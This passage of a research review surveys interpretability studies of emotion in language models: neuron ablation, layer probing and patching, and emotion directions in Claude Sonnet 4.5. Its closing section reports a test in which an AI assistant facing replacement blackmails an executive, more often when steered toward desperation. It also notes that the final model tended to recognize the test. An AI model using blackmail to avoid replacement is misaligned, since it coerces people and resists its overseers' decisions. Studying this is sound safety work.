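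The researchers also varied how many neurons they silenced in the 70B model, from 1% to 5%. Silencing 1% reduced accuracy on surprise by more than 20%, and silencing more reduced it by only 21% to 22%. (These declines are relative to the starting accuracy, since the fall from 93.17% to 73.83% is 19 points.) The decline at 1% matches the effect of silencing the whole original surprise set, so the percentages most likely refer to the share of the network selected, not the share of that set. On this reading, neurons beyond the most selective 1% added almost nothing to the effect on surprise. For anger, the decline roughly doubled over the same range, from about 2% to between 4% and 5%.

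In the 70B model, silencing the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise by 4.15% in the bottom layers, by 10.46% in the middle layers and by 20.75% in all layers. Accuracy on surprise therefore depended on a small share of the neurons, but these were not confined to one range of layers. For disgust, silencing the neurons in the top layers lowered accuracy by 1.63%, silencing those in the bottom layers sometimes raised it, and silencing those in all layers left it nearly unchanged. Silencing all layers at once can therefore hide effects that cancel out, although changes this small could also be noise.

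### The same model with a different result

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, also studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations with emotion labels assigned by people. They first tried two standard ways of silencing neurons: setting the activation to zero, and replacing it with the average activation of the other neurons in the layer. Neither worked reliably, so they designed a third method, adaptive masking. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

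| Method | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +5.46 | +4.32 | +7.92 | +1.22 | −2.85 | +3.47 |
| Average of other neurons | +6.79 | −1.13 | +5.84 | +5.37 | −3.59 | +5.62 |
| Adaptive | −9.25 | −8.63 | −10.14 | −7.85 | −11.42 | −14.26 |

Zeroing the supposed emotion neurons made the model better at recognizing five of the six emotions. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that complementary neurons compensate for the zeroed ones, a form of self-repair. They designed adaptive masking to weaken neurons without triggering this compensation. Recognition fell consistently under adaptive masking, which they regard as evidence that the neurons are causally relevant.

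Adaptive masking differs from zeroing in how it ranks neurons as well as in strength. For each neuron, the researchers take the absolute difference between its average activation on sentences with the target emotion and its average on all other sentences, then divide by its overall average. They select the top 10% of neurons, or nearly 46,000 in a model with about 459,000, compared with the top 1% in the entropy ranking. Because the measure uses an absolute difference, the set can include neurons that are less active on the target emotion as well as those that are more active.

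The method then reduces each selected neuron's activation n to

n × (1 − α A / A_max)

where α sets the strength and A / A_max is the neuron's activation relative to its maximum. With α at 0.5, a neuron at its maximum loses half of its activation, and a neuron at half its maximum loses a quarter.

In the last step, the researchers check accuracy on a development set, which they keep separate from the test data. If accuracy has not fallen below its original level, they strengthen the intervention by raising both α and the threshold for selecting neurons, then try again. Because they repeat this until accuracy falls, a fall on the development set is not evidence that the method found the right neurons.

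The test data give a fairer check, since Zheng and colleagues used them only once, for the final results. Accuracy fell on those data and on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. But if weakening 46,000 neurons does general damage, accuracy will fall on new conversations too. The researchers report no random control for any of the three methods. Such a control would run the same feedback procedure on a random 10% of neurons and test whether accuracy falls by the same 8 to 14 points.

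They also do not report how weakening one emotion's neurons affects the other emotions. If the disgust mask lowered accuracy on all six emotions by 14 points, the neurons would be important to the task but not specific to disgust. Adaptive masking also lowered accuracy on metaphor, hyperbole, humor and sarcasm by 4 to 13 points when they applied it to neurons chosen for those devices. The method may find the right neurons in every case, or it may lower accuracy whatever the neurons do.

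The comparison also doesn't test the compensation hypothesis, because both the neurons and the method of silencing changed. To test it, researchers would have to zero the same 10% of neurons that they weakened. If accuracy rose after zeroing and fell after weakening, compensation would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Why the two Llama studies might disagree

Both teams used entropy to select 1% of the network in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then set the disgust neurons to zero. Lee and colleagues found a fall of 59 points, while Zheng and colleagues found a rise of 3. The two studies used different data and most likely silenced different neurons.

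The two teams report different locations for the neurons. In the 8B model, Lee and colleagues found relatively few emotion neurons in the first layers. The number rose sharply in the middle layers, then declined, with a slight rise near the end. Zheng and colleagues found low values through the first 25 of 32 layers and a peak at the top. Their description refers partly to how active the neurons are, so the two profiles may not measure quite the same thing. Even so, the two teams probably did not silence the same neurons.

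The formulas may have contributed. Lee and colleagues convert firing rates into shares before computing entropy. The formula that Zheng and colleagues print uses the rates themselves, which favors neurons that fire rarely. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens for all six emotions would score 0.28, lower than the 0.46 of the selective neuron in the first row of the table above, so it would count as the better emotion neuron even though it has no preference. If the experiment followed the printed formula, many of the selected neurons may have had little to do with emotion, and we would not expect zeroing them to hurt recognition.

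The data could also explain part of the conflict. Lee and colleagues found and tested their neurons on dialogues that one model wrote to express a single emotion vividly. These dialogues are less varied than everyday conversations and may resemble each other closely. If the tested model separates disgust from anger by a similar small margin in nearly all of them, a modest disturbance could reverse thousands of answers.

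Zheng and colleagues found that zeroing neurons raised accuracy on the same five emotions in both DailyDialog and IEMOCAP, so the choice of test data alone seems unlikely to explain the result. But neither dataset resembles the synthetic dialogues. A direct test would silence each team's disgust neurons on both kinds of dialogue. If only Lee and colleagues' neurons mattered on both, how the neurons were selected would explain the result, whereas if either set mattered only on the synthetic dialogues, the test data would explain it.

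### Emotion neurons in audio-language models

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison of selection methods. It studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which take speech as input and answer in text. Each model received a speech clip and chose the speaker's emotion from five numbered options. The researchers shuffled the numbers for every clip so that a preference for a particular number could not favor one emotion.

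They used three collections of emotional speech: IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast. They computed the firing rates of a model's neurons on clips it had labeled correctly, then selected 0.5% of neurons for each emotion by entropy, mean difference or contrast margin. They also tried a simpler method, taking the neurons with the highest firing rate for the emotion and ignoring the other emotions. As a control, they used a random set of the same size and averaged the results over five draws.

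The researchers then silenced each set and tested the model on separate clips, both for the emotion that the set belonged to and for the other four. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target emotion and then for the others:

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Highest firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
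| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean difference | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Contrast margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Silencing the neurons picked by mean difference or contrast margin lowered recognition of the target emotion by 12 to 15 points and left the other emotions almost unchanged. The pattern held in all three models and on all three collections, though the size of the effect varied. For Qwen2.5-Omni with contrast margin, it ranged from 7.4 points on MSP-Podcast to 19.6 on MELD. These results are the strongest evidence for localized recognition among the experiments that silence neurons, because they include a random control and show that the damage is specific to the target emotion.

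Silencing the neurons selected by entropy had no useful effect in two models and a moderate one in the third. The worked example suggests that this is because entropy favors neurons that fire rarely, so silencing them affects few tokens. The mean difference and the margin favor neurons whose activity changes on many tokens. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result is a reason for caution about the Llama studies, both of which used entropy to find emotion neurons.

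Qwen2.5-Omni's text-producing part has 28 layers with 18,944 neurons each, so a 0.5% set contains about 2,650 neurons. That is a small share of the network but far more than a single neuron. When the researchers silenced more neurons, performance on the target emotion fell further, but so did performance on the other emotions.

The models also kept much of their ability. Before any neurons were silenced, Qwen2.5-Omni labeled about 46% of clips correctly, averaged over the three collections. A loss of 13.5 points leaves its accuracy on the target emotion at about 33%, well above the 20% expected from guessing. With the mean-difference neurons silenced, the corresponding accuracy is about 43% for Kimi-Audio and 38% for Audio Flamingo 3. Other neurons or other parts of the network must therefore carry some of the information.

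Accuracy on the target emotion can also fall because a model becomes less likely to choose that emotion for any clip. If silencing the anger neurons has this effect, the model will miss more angry clips, but it will also mislabel fewer sad and happy ones as angry, so accuracy on those emotions will rise. The contrast-margin results show signs of this. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on the target emotion fell by 13.5 points, while accuracy on the other four rose by an average of 1.75 points each, or 7 points in total. These gains offset about half of the loss, so accuracy over all five emotions fell by only 1.3 points.

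On this reading, the neurons still affect the model's decision, and the effect is specific to one emotion. But they may partly set how readily the model gives a label, as well as helping it detect the emotion in the audio. Counting how often the model gives each answer, including when it is wrong, would separate the two effects.

Amplifying the same neurons had a smaller, opposite effect. Accuracy on the target emotion rose by 2 to 3 points when the neurons were picked by mean difference or contrast margin, and accuracy on other emotions fell by less than one point on average. Amplifying random neurons had almost no effect.

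Zhao and colleagues also selected neurons on one speech collection and silenced them while testing on another. Many of the effects carried over, but their strength depended on the emotion and on the pair of collections. Neurons for neutral speech transferred least well. The researchers suggest that a model may label speech neutral when it detects no other emotion, in which case there may be no stable set of neutral neurons.

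### Different languages select different neurons

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, extended the work to four models and 12 languages. They selected neurons by contrast margin separately in eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu, and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing. The sets for different languages overlapped very little, even within the same model.

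A lack of data does not seem to be the cause, because using more than about 50 examples in a language did not make its neurons more useful in other languages. The rankings used to choose the sets had weak to moderate correlations and were more alike than the sets themselves, as one would expect if many neurons have similar scores. When thousands of neurons are almost tied, small differences between two datasets decide which ones fall in the top 0.5%, so two sets can differ greatly even if the neurons just outside each set are nearly as selective as those inside it.

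To find neurons that are selective in every language, Zhao and colleagues standardized each neuron's scores within each language and then computed

combined score = average across languages − λ × standard deviation across languages

A larger λ penalizes neurons whose selectivity varies between languages. Silencing the selected neurons impaired recognition of the target emotion, even in languages not used to select them. In these tests, the combined sets did at least as well as the best single-language sets, except when neurons were amplified in Qwen2.5-Omni. The effects were largest and most stable for anger, happiness and sadness.

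Some neurons matter across languages, but much of the selectivity varies by language. Among the highest-ranked neurons, emotion explained 30% of the variation in firing in the same way for every language in Qwen2.5-Omni, the lowest share of the four models, and 59% in MiniCPM-o-4.5, the highest. The researchers had only one collection of recordings for each language, so some of the remaining variation may come from differences in actors, microphones or labeling rather than language.

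These findings make the conflict between the two Llama studies less surprising. If using recordings in two languages can lead researchers to largely different neurons in one model, using synthetic dialogues and everyday conversations may too. A list of emotion neurons depends on both the model and the data researchers used to select them.

### Selective neurons and necessary neurons

An older experiment shows that a neuron can track a feature of emotion without being needed to recognize emotions. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023), Li, Su and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a 36,864-neuron model trained to fill in missing words. For each of 27 emotions, they trained a prompt of artificial tokens that led the model to answer whether a Reddit comment expressed that emotion. They then gave the model each prompt without a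 comment and recorded every neuron's activation.

People rated the same 27 emotions on 14 attributes, such as how pleasant they are, how much they resemble a disgusted face and how fair the events that cause them seem. Li and colleagues counted a neuron as a pleasantness neuron if its activation differed most between the emotions that people rated as most different in pleasantness, and they matched neurons to the other attributes in the same way. Every attribute had matching neurons, and these were spread over all layers.

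The researchers silenced the best-matching neurons, 1,500 to 6,000 at a time, by setting them to zero. They then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from silencing the same number of random neurons. For 12 of the 14 attributes, silencing the selected neurons reduced accuracy significantly more for at least one set size. The difference was clearest at 4,000 neurons, about 11% of the network.

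The exceptions were resemblance to a disgusted face and whether the causes of an emotion concern oneself. Neurons tracked both attributes, and both attributes helped predict which emotions people consider similar. But silencing these neurons had no reliable effect beyond that of silencing random neurons, so the model did not seem to rely on them to recognize emotions in comments.

In Audio Flamingo 3, by contrast, silencing the neurons with the highest firing rates for an emotion lowered accuracy by about 35 points for that emotion and for all the others, which left the model close to guessing. Those neurons were necessary for the task but not specific to the emotion Zhao and colleagues chose them for. A researcher who tested only the target emotion would have seen the largest effect in the study and might have mistaken them for the best emotion neurons.

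Studies that only measure activity cannot separate these cases. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examined the activity of XLM-R, a multilingual model further trained to classify emotions in English text, on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences. Joy appeared as moderate variation across many units and sadness as a few sharp peaks. The researchers interpreted this as a distributed code for joy and a more localized one for sadness. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units behaved consistently in all four languages, and 35% responded strongly in only one.

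The units in this study are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector, not neurons inside an MLP, so neither pattern shows how many neurons are involved. The model was also a weak classifier outside English, scoring between 0.35 and 0.44 out of 1. Singh and colleagues did not silence any units, but they name ablation as a next step to test whether the model needs the ones they identified.

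## Is emotion processing concentrated at certain depths of the network?

The clearest evidence that some layers matter more than others for emotion comes from a task in which a model names the emotion in a text. In ten models, the middle layers largely determine the answer. Other measures, such as how well a layer's arrangement of emotions matches human ratings of pleasantness, peak at very different depths in different models.

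### How a model arrives at an emotion label

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) studied models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. It used crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short texts in which people describe an event that made them feel a particular emotion. Examples include "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride) and "A housemate came at me with a knife" (fear).

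The prompt gave two solved examples and then a new text, followed by "Answer:". The researchers counted as the model's answer whichever of 13 labels (12 emotions and "neutral") it scored highest as the next word. The models matched the writer's own label roughly 40% of the time or more, while human readers match it about 50% of the time and guessing would match it about 7% of the time. For the rest of the work, the researchers used only the texts each model had labeled correctly, at least 2,700 per model.

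They trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, at three places in each layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, probe accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then hardly changed. In the other models, accuracy also leveled off around the middle layers.

Because only correct answers were kept, the label that the probe has to predict is also the model's own answer. The final residual stream must contain that answer, so high accuracy in the last layers is guaranteed. The more informative result is that accuracy came close to its final level long before the last layer. Low accuracy in the early layers is less informative, because a probe with one hidden layer of its own predicted the label considerably better from those layers, though its accuracy also peaked around layer 10.

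To find out which layers affect the answer, Tak and colleagues patched activations from one text into the model's run on a text with a different emotion. They replaced the last token's activations in five neighboring layers at once and counted how often the answer changed to the first text's emotion. Patching attention outputs worked only in a limited band, around layers 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B, and patching MLP outputs worked in a slightly later band. Patching the residual stream failed in the early layers but worked from about layer 10 to the end, as expected, because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers.

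The researchers propose a two-step mechanism. First, attention heads in a few middle layers gather emotional information from the earlier words and add it to the residual stream at the last token. The MLPs just after them then process it. By the later layers, the answer is already in the residual stream, and further attention contributes little.

A knockout test supports this account. The researchers replaced a block's output with zeros or with a random vector of the same length. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy fell clearly when they knocked out the attention block in layer 10, and much less when they knocked out that layer's MLP. Knocking out attention in later layers had little effect, even when they did so at every token position at once.

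They also ran a control task to check whether the middle layers handle any question in this format. They kept the prompt's structure but asked for the first word of each text. Patching attention outputs then worked best in the final layers, so the model does not settle every answer around layer 10. But a model can copy a first word without interpreting the text. A closer control would be to ask the model whether a text is about work or family, for example. If it settled that answer in the same middle layers, those layers would be interpreting text in general, not just emotion.

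### Whole layers and single units

These experiments show that emotion processing is concentrated at certain depths, but they act on whole blocks, so they can't show whether it is also concentrated in a few heads or neurons within those blocks. Each attention block in Llama 3.2 1B has 32 heads, so a window of five layers covers 160 of the model's 512 heads. The corresponding MLP window covers 40,960 neurons.

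A five-layer window also covers nearly a third of this model's layers, so the edges of the band are imprecise. Tak and colleagues repeated the attention patching with windows of one and three layers. The effect was weaker but still peaked at layer 10. They report that patching is less effective in larger models unless the window is wide, which suggests that emotion processing is spread over more layers in those models.

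Wang and colleagues object that the effects in this study are unstable across layers, and infer that emotion may arise from interactions between layers rather than from isolated modules. They don't say which results they mean, but their description best fits a set of steering experiments on appraisals. An appraisal is a judgment about an event, such as how pleasant it is or who is responsible for it. According to appraisal theories in psychology, these judgments give rise to emotions. The crowd-enVENT writers had rated their own events this way, so the researchers could find a direction in the stream for each appraisal. They removed the part of each direction that overlapped with the other appraisals, then steered Llama 3.2 1B with the rest.

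Steering at layer 9 changed the answers largely as appraisal theory predicts. Raising pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride", and lowering other people's responsibility produced more "guilt". Doing both made "pride" more common and "joy" disappear. In early layers, strong steering toward pleasantness sometimes made "joy" and "pride" less common, and in late layers steering had little effect.

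The effects do vary by layer, then, but localization by depth predicts variation of this kind. If the middle layers overwrite whatever the early layers hold about emotion, as Tak and colleagues suggest, steering early should be unreliable. The objection has more force against the idea of an isolated module, and knockout experiments by Keeman give it some support. He removed one block at a time and counted a block as critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%. The table shows how many blocks were critical for texts with emotion words, and then for vignettes without them:

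| Model (instruction-tuned) | Layers | Critical attention blocks | Critical MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 1 / 12 | 4 / 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

On texts with emotion words, the smallest model had only one critical attention block, in layer 9, which agrees well with the patching. On texts without emotion words, the same model needed most of its attention blocks. A band of layers may therefore look narrower when the texts are easy. This matters for the ten-model study because it left out every text that a model got wrong, and those texts were probably harder on average. However, Keeman used only 80 texts with emotion words and 96 without, so a difference of one or two blocks means little.

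In the larger models, almost no single block was critical. This could mean that emotion processing is spread over the whole depth, or that neighboring layers do overlapping work and can compensate for one another. The second explanation fits better with the knockouts by Tak and colleagues, who removed three or five neighboring layers at a time and report that, across their models, attention stops mattering after a certain depth.

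The two studies' findings on attention also differ. In Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues found that the last token begins to attend to emotionally important words at layer 9. Keeman found that attention went mainly to the start-of-text marker, punctuation and the labels in the solved examples, whether or not the text contained emotion words. The findings may be compatible, because Tigges and colleagues showed that models can store the sentiment of a phrase at the comma after it. A head that attends to punctuation may therefore still be collecting emotional information.

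### Where probes find the strongest signal

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes at five depths to tell apart six emotions and neutral text. Their data were about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, some of them real and others rewritten or invented by the language model Qwen3-32B, which also supplied the labels. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 14%:

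| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (before the first layer) | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Most of the signal is readable a quarter of the way through the network. The peaks are also small. In Llama, accuracy changes by less than one point between the middle and the end. Based on these figures, emotion becomes readable early and stays readable, rather than being present only in the middle.

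How early probes can detect emotion depends on what they have to distinguish. In the six models Keeman tested, probes that only separated emotional from neutral text reached maximum accuracy between 9% and 38% of the way through the network. Probes that distinguished eight emotions were most accurate deeper in the network, at 43% to 75% of depth for attention outputs and often later still for MLP outputs.

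Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labeled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. At each layer, they trained classifiers to distinguish each pair of emotions using activations averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. Average accuracy generally rose toward the middle of the network and dipped slightly at the end. The variation across layers was small in Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy was above 90% in every layer, and large in Mistral-7B, where it ranged from about 55% to 89%.

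They also drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions for each layer, treating each classifier's accuracy as a distance so that emotions that are hard to tell apart lie close together. They compared these maps with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In Mistral and Llama, these were mostly late layers.

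These counts depend on the method. With a different mapping technique, the number of matching layers rose to 41 in Gemma and fell to 10 in Mistral. When Choi and Weber measured distance by the angle between average activations, they found broad agreement with human ratings across all layers. A layer that fails one of these tests may still represent valence and arousal in a way another test detects.

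### Valence rises in one model and falls in another

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) compared two small open models, Apertus-8B (32 layers) and Google's Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers). Each model wrote nine short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. The researchers ran both models on both sets of stories and averaged the residual stream at each layer to get a vector for each emotion. They then removed from these vectors the main directions of variation in 40 neutral stories, to reduce what the vectors had in common with ordinary text.

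They then found the first principal component at each layer, which is the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, and correlated the emotions' positions along it with human valence ratings. These are the correlations for the stories that Gemma wrote:

| Layer | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
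| 22 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

In Apertus, the main difference between emotions is almost unrelated to valence until about layer 20, and then matches it closely. In Gemma, it matches valence in the early layers, most strongly at layer 16, but no longer does at layer 17. Both patterns also appeared with the stories that Apertus wrote. Because the two models differ in architecture, training data and later fine-tuning, the researchers can't say which of these explains the contrast.

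To see whether the whole arrangement of emotions had changed as well, van der Ben and colleagues used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, one subtracts the average emotion vector and then takes the dot product of every pair of emotions, which gives a table K with 171 rows and 171 columns. If L is the same table for another layer, then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

with each sum running over all pairs of emotions i and j. CKA is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from scale, and near 0 if they have little in common.

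CKA depends only on how the emotion vectors relate to each other, so rotating them all together does not change it. Suppose joy is at (2, 0) and grief is at (−2, 0) in one layer, and they are at (0, 2) and (0, −2) in the next. In both layers, the dot product is 4 for each emotion with itself and −4 for joy with grief, so CKA is 1. But the direction from grief to joy has rotated by 90 degrees, so its cosine similarity between the two layers is 0.

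In Gemma-4-E4B, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers and did not drop sharply where the valence correlation collapsed. In Apertus, CKA showed two stable blocks of layers, one up to layer 11 and one from layer 22, with a transition between them. The valence directions were much less stable across layers than the overall arrangement measured by CKA. When each model was tested on its own stories, the cosine similarity between valence directions in neighboring layers was at most about 0.55 in Gemma, and no two layers in Apertus had a similarity above 0.49. The researchers note that the direction they recovered in Apertus on these stories may be noise.

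They conclude that the arrangement of emotions can stay similar while the valence axis rotates. But rotation alone cannot explain the collapse in Gemma. In the example with joy and grief, the first principal component separates the two emotions equally well before and after the rotation. The correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.14, so some other difference between emotions must have replaced valence as the largest. A small shift could cause this if, for example, valence accounted for 30% of the variation and another property for 28%. Valence would then still be present in the later layers, but outside the first component.

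*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found this kind of mixing for arousal in another Google model, Gemma-2-27B. The study ran the model on 205,200 stories, 1,200 for each of the same 171 emotions. At layer 26 of 46, the second principal component alone had an absolute correlation of only 0.41 with human arousal ratings, but the best combination of the second and third components reached 0.71. The correlation for valence did not collapse in this model. It was about 0.5 in the early layers and stayed above 0.7 through most of the second half, so not all Gemma models have an early peak. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the arrangement of emotions is also stable across the middle and late layers.

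Emotion directions do not always rotate across layers. Those that Wang and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-3B stayed nearly parallel throughout the deeper layers. They compared replies to the same event in six requested tones, which gives a cleaner contrast than the nine stories per emotion that van der Ben and colleagues used, so some of the apparent rotation in the two small models could come from noisy estimates. If the directions do rotate, a steering vector taken from one layer may fail at another. Van der Ben and colleagues did not intervene on either model and left that test to future work.

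### What the models have in common

The peaks line up only loosely when one expresses them as a share of each network's depth:

| Model | Measure | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Patching attention changes the emotion label | 56–69% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Steering changes the emotion of the output | 44–61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Most accurate emotion probe | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | Most accurate emotion probe | 75% |
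| Gemma-2-9B | Emotion pairs easiest to tell apart | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | Emotion pairs easiest to tell apart | 84% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Strongest valence correlation | 31–38% |
| Apertus-8B | Strongest valence correlation | 72–97% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Strongest valence correlation | 74% |

Both measures that involve intervening on the model point to the middle layers. The second comes from the vision-language study by Zhang and colleagues, who steered one layer at a time and found little effect in the early layers. Emotion labels also tend to become easier to read over the first half of a network, with little gain at the end. But the depth at which valence is strongest differs between models, and the probe peaks are too flat and varied to identify an emotion region.

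### Reading emotion at a layer and producing it there

A probe can detect emotion at a layer that does no emotion processing itself. For example, a probe at layer 20 may be detecting information that layer 5 added to the residual stream, or that was already in the input words.

To measure how much emotional information came from the words themselves, Hollowell took the fixed vectors that Gemma-2-27B assigns to tokens before any layer runs, averaged them over each story and repeated the analysis. The correlation with human valence ratings was already 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The valence correlation and the overall arrangement of emotions changed little through roughly the first 20 layers. Those layers therefore contain a good deal of information about valence, but the stories' vocabulary could supply most of it. The correlation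 for arousal, however, rose from 0.18 in the token vectors to 0.67 at layer 31, so the network's own processing must account for most of it.

This is compatible with the results of Zhang and Zhong, whose probes performed at chance before the first layer, because those probes used only the last token of the input. In a chat prompt, that token is normally part of the template and is the same for every text, so its initial vector contains no information about emotion. The result shows that the information had not yet reached the last token, but the emotional words a few positions earlier may have already carried plenty of it.

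The same distinction limits what the patching experiments establish. Patching a block's output comes closer than probing the stream to finding where a change originates, because the output contains only what that block adds. But an attention block can copy information that earlier layers computed at other tokens. The band at layers 9 to 11 may therefore be where emotional information reaches the last token, after the model has already interpreted the event at the words that describe it. Tak and colleagues tested several positions near the end of the prompt and found a clear band only at the last one, but patching one token at a time could easily miss information spread over a whole sentence. Patching all the words of the description together, one layer at a time, would show how early the model's interpretation of the event can change its answer.

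## How many units share in an emotion direction?

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives strong evidence that emotion directions affect what a language model does, but it did not count the neurons and attention heads that write them. A study of Llama-3.1-8B came closer, concluding that most neurons in every layer are selective for emotion, although the percentages it reports are higher than its test should allow. Other researchers have split emotions into dozens of smaller features, but these features are not individual neurons or attention heads.

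### Finding 171 emotion directions

For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. It was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behavior, dialogue and circumstances.

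The researchers then ran the model on the stories. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Next, they averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which removed what the stories had in common.

The resulting vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues, much as van der Ben and colleagues did with neutral stories. They removed enough directions to account for half of the variance in the dialogues.

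The uncleaned vectors gave similar results but fluctuated more from token to token. Most of the experiments used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose from a safe to a dangerous amount changed the emotion scores just before the model's reply.

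The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, position along the first component correlates with valence (r = 0.81) and position along the second with arousal (r = 0.66). Hollowell found a similar first component in Gemma-2-27B. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because they expect a much simpler model of word meaning to show similar structure.

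Two directions cover 41% of the variance, and the other 59% lies along further directions. These percentages describe how many directions it takes to tell the emotions apart, not how many neurons contribute to each one.

### From emotional words to emotional context

The arrangement of the emotions is fairly stable from the early-middle layers onward, but the directions respond to different things at different depths. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, a user says that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the two versions differed mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, they still differed during the description of the party, and the "happy" score was much higher in the "good" version just before the model's reply.

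In a second pair, a user had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. Early layers showed no consistent difference between the digits "1" and "8". In late layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, even though the user felt great in both cases. Early layers also responded similarly at the emotion word to "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to almost zero.

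The late layers also represented which person felt which emotion. In 16 texts about two people with different emotions, a later word for one of them, such as "her", had little emotional content in early layers. In later layers, it activated the direction for that person's emotion and not the other person's.

So different units probably write the same direction at different points. The word "terrified" can raise the "terrified" score through its own token vector, before any layer has run. The digit "8" can raise it only after attention heads have brought in information about the drug. A count of the neurons and heads that write an emotion direction would therefore apply only to the layers and kinds of text it was measured on. A model might need few units for an explicit emotion word and many more for an implied danger.

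### What changes when researchers steer along the directions

To measure the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities and asked it to choose between them in pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that raised the "blissful" score tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those that raised the "hostile" score tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74).

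The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities, but not while it read the rest. Steering toward "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that used to win half of its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after a 212-point gain and 15% after a 303-point loss.

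The effect of steering depended on the emotion. Across 35 directions, the change in preference closely followed the correlation that the researchers had measured without steering (r = 0.85). The added vectors were half the typical length of the residual stream, which is large enough that they might have disrupted the model's processing in general, but general disruption would not explain this pattern.

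A much weaker intervention changed more serious behavior. In one test, the model plays an assistant at a company. It learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too likely to recognize the test. They steered with vectors 5% as long as the typical residual stream:

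| Steering | Responses with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |

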